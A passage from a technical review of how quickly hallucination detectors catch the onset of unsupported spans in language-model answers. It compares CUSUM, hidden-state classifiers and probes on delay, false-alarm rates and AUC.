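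Itkin's explanation is that the features of supported and unsupported tokens differ less in their average values than in how widely those values vary. The difference in averages is only 0.40 nats, and a score that drifts upwards mainly picks up such differences. One detector that used the variation caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, at a similar delay, although Itkin tested it only on answers from open models. Itkin suggests that better features, including ones from a model's hidden states, could help more.

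However, if the true value of *D* is much lower than 3.5 nats, the gap between the detectors and the limit is less than ninefold, and the detectors leave less evidence unused.

### False alarms in a 500-token answer

Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer with errors at the average RAGTruth rate, and a detector with a budget of one false alarm per 100 supported tokens monitors all of it. About 477 tokens would be supported, so the detector would raise about five false alarms. At 0.0044 onsets per supported token, the answer would contain about two onsets. If the detector caught 24–40% of onsets, it would catch 0.5 to 0.8 per answer on average. Perhaps one alarm in ten, or at best one in seven, would follow a real onset.

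This is only an illustration, because Itkin's results cover the first onset in much shorter answers, error rates differ between tasks, and a detector that kept running after each alarm could catch more. But it shows that a budget of 100 is loose. If false alarms arrived at random, at an average of one per 100 tokens, 73% of entirely supported 130-token answers would trigger at least one.

In theory, a much stricter false-alarm budget adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens per false alarm. With one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, the formula gives a delay of 2.6 tokens for *D* = 3.5 and 11.8 tokens for *I* = 0.78. Most spans would end before 11.8 tokens, and the actual delay would probably be longer, since the formula also underestimated it at one false alarm per 100 tokens. A stricter budget is therefore likely to do more harm by missing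 spans than by delaying detection.

### What the labels and features leave out

RAGTruth labels true facts as unsupported if the source document omits them, so these delays do not show how quickly a detector would flag that a model had run out of stored knowledge.

The labels can also add to the measured delay. In the ultrasound example described earlier, the conflict with the source begins seven words after the labelled onset, so a detector that reacted to the conflict immediately would still have a measured delay of seven words.

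On the other hand, some of the detectors' input features may make them look faster than they would be in use. According to Itkin's companion paper, these features include each word's relative position in the answer and a score for whether the document supports the whole sentence containing the word. Both normally depend on words the model has yet to write. Unless Itkin changed these features for the onset experiments, a detector running during generation would have less information and probably longer delays.

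None of the features, including TinyLlama's probabilities, uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Entity probes, which read hidden states, clearly outperform token entropy in long answers, so hidden states might also allow earlier alarms.

### Timing with hidden states

In the most relevant test of hidden states on RAGTruth, *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) trained classifiers to label each token as the start of an unsupported span, a continuation of one, or neither. On questions answered by Mistral 7B, the most precise classifier that used Mistral's own hidden states found 21% of the onsets at the exact token, and 41% of the tokens it marked as onsets were correct. It processes the whole answer in both directions, so it cannot flag an onset during generation.

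A simpler network in the same study could, because it reads the hidden states of one token at a time. It found 26% of onsets at the exact token, and 19% of its alarms were correct. With 57 onsets among 11,914 tokens, that is about 15 correct alarms and 64 false ones, or one false alarm per 185 tokens. These results look much better than those of Itkin's recurrent CUSUM, which caught 24% of onsets after an average of 11.5 tokens, with nearly twice as many false alarms. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the network caught only about 15 onsets, Itkin's test also covered other tasks and models, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier only once.

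Their results also show that a detector with a high AUC can still miss most onsets and raise mostly false alarms. The same kind of network had an AUC of 0.90 for onset tokens in answers by the small model SmolLM2. At the chosen threshold, it found 39% of those tokens, and about two-thirds of its alarms were false.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) reports the only explicit delay for a hidden-state detector of factual errors. The detector measures how the hidden state changes from layer to layer at each token, and its score passes 0.70 within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of an error's onset. Without a false-alarm rate, this short delay is weak evidence of accuracy, because a detector that flagged every token would have no delay. The answers were at most 256 tokens long, and it is unclear from the paper whether the average includes errors that the detector never flagged. According to the paper's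 token-level figures, the detector missed about a third of the tokens in false names.

*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar rule to reasoning by small models, but acknowledges that measuring the rule's detection delay directly would require text with marked change points.

The most careful study of probe timing concerns a failure other than confabulation, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches its length limit. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to raise an alarm before the loop began. They set each threshold so that about 5% of normal answers would trigger a false alarm, then compared the timing of the first alarm with the start of the loop.

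| Model | AUC for whole answers | First alarm before the loop | Random alarms before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probes have nearly identical AUCs, but one usually reacts long after the loop has started. Even a rule that flags only the last permitted token had an AUC above 0.998, because every loop runs to the token limit. The choice of layer affected timing much more than AUC. In Apertus, probes at every layer had an AUC above 0.96, but the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the worst layer did.

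The long warnings are unlikely to carry over to confabulation. A loop can fill thousands of tokens, and on Apertus and Llama it typically starts after a normal answer would have ended, so the probes may partly respond to length. A false medal takes up two tokens in the middle of an otherwise normal sentence. De Negri and colleagues leave hallucinated entities to future work.

Their method would suit the entity probes that Obeso and colleagues trained. An experimenter could set an alarm threshold on fully supported answers, run the probes on new biographies, and record how far each alarm is from the first wrong token of a name or date. The experimenter would also need to compare these distances with those for random alarms. Prasad and colleagues counted an average of 17.5 unsupported entities per LongFact++ answer, so even a random alarm would often be close to one.
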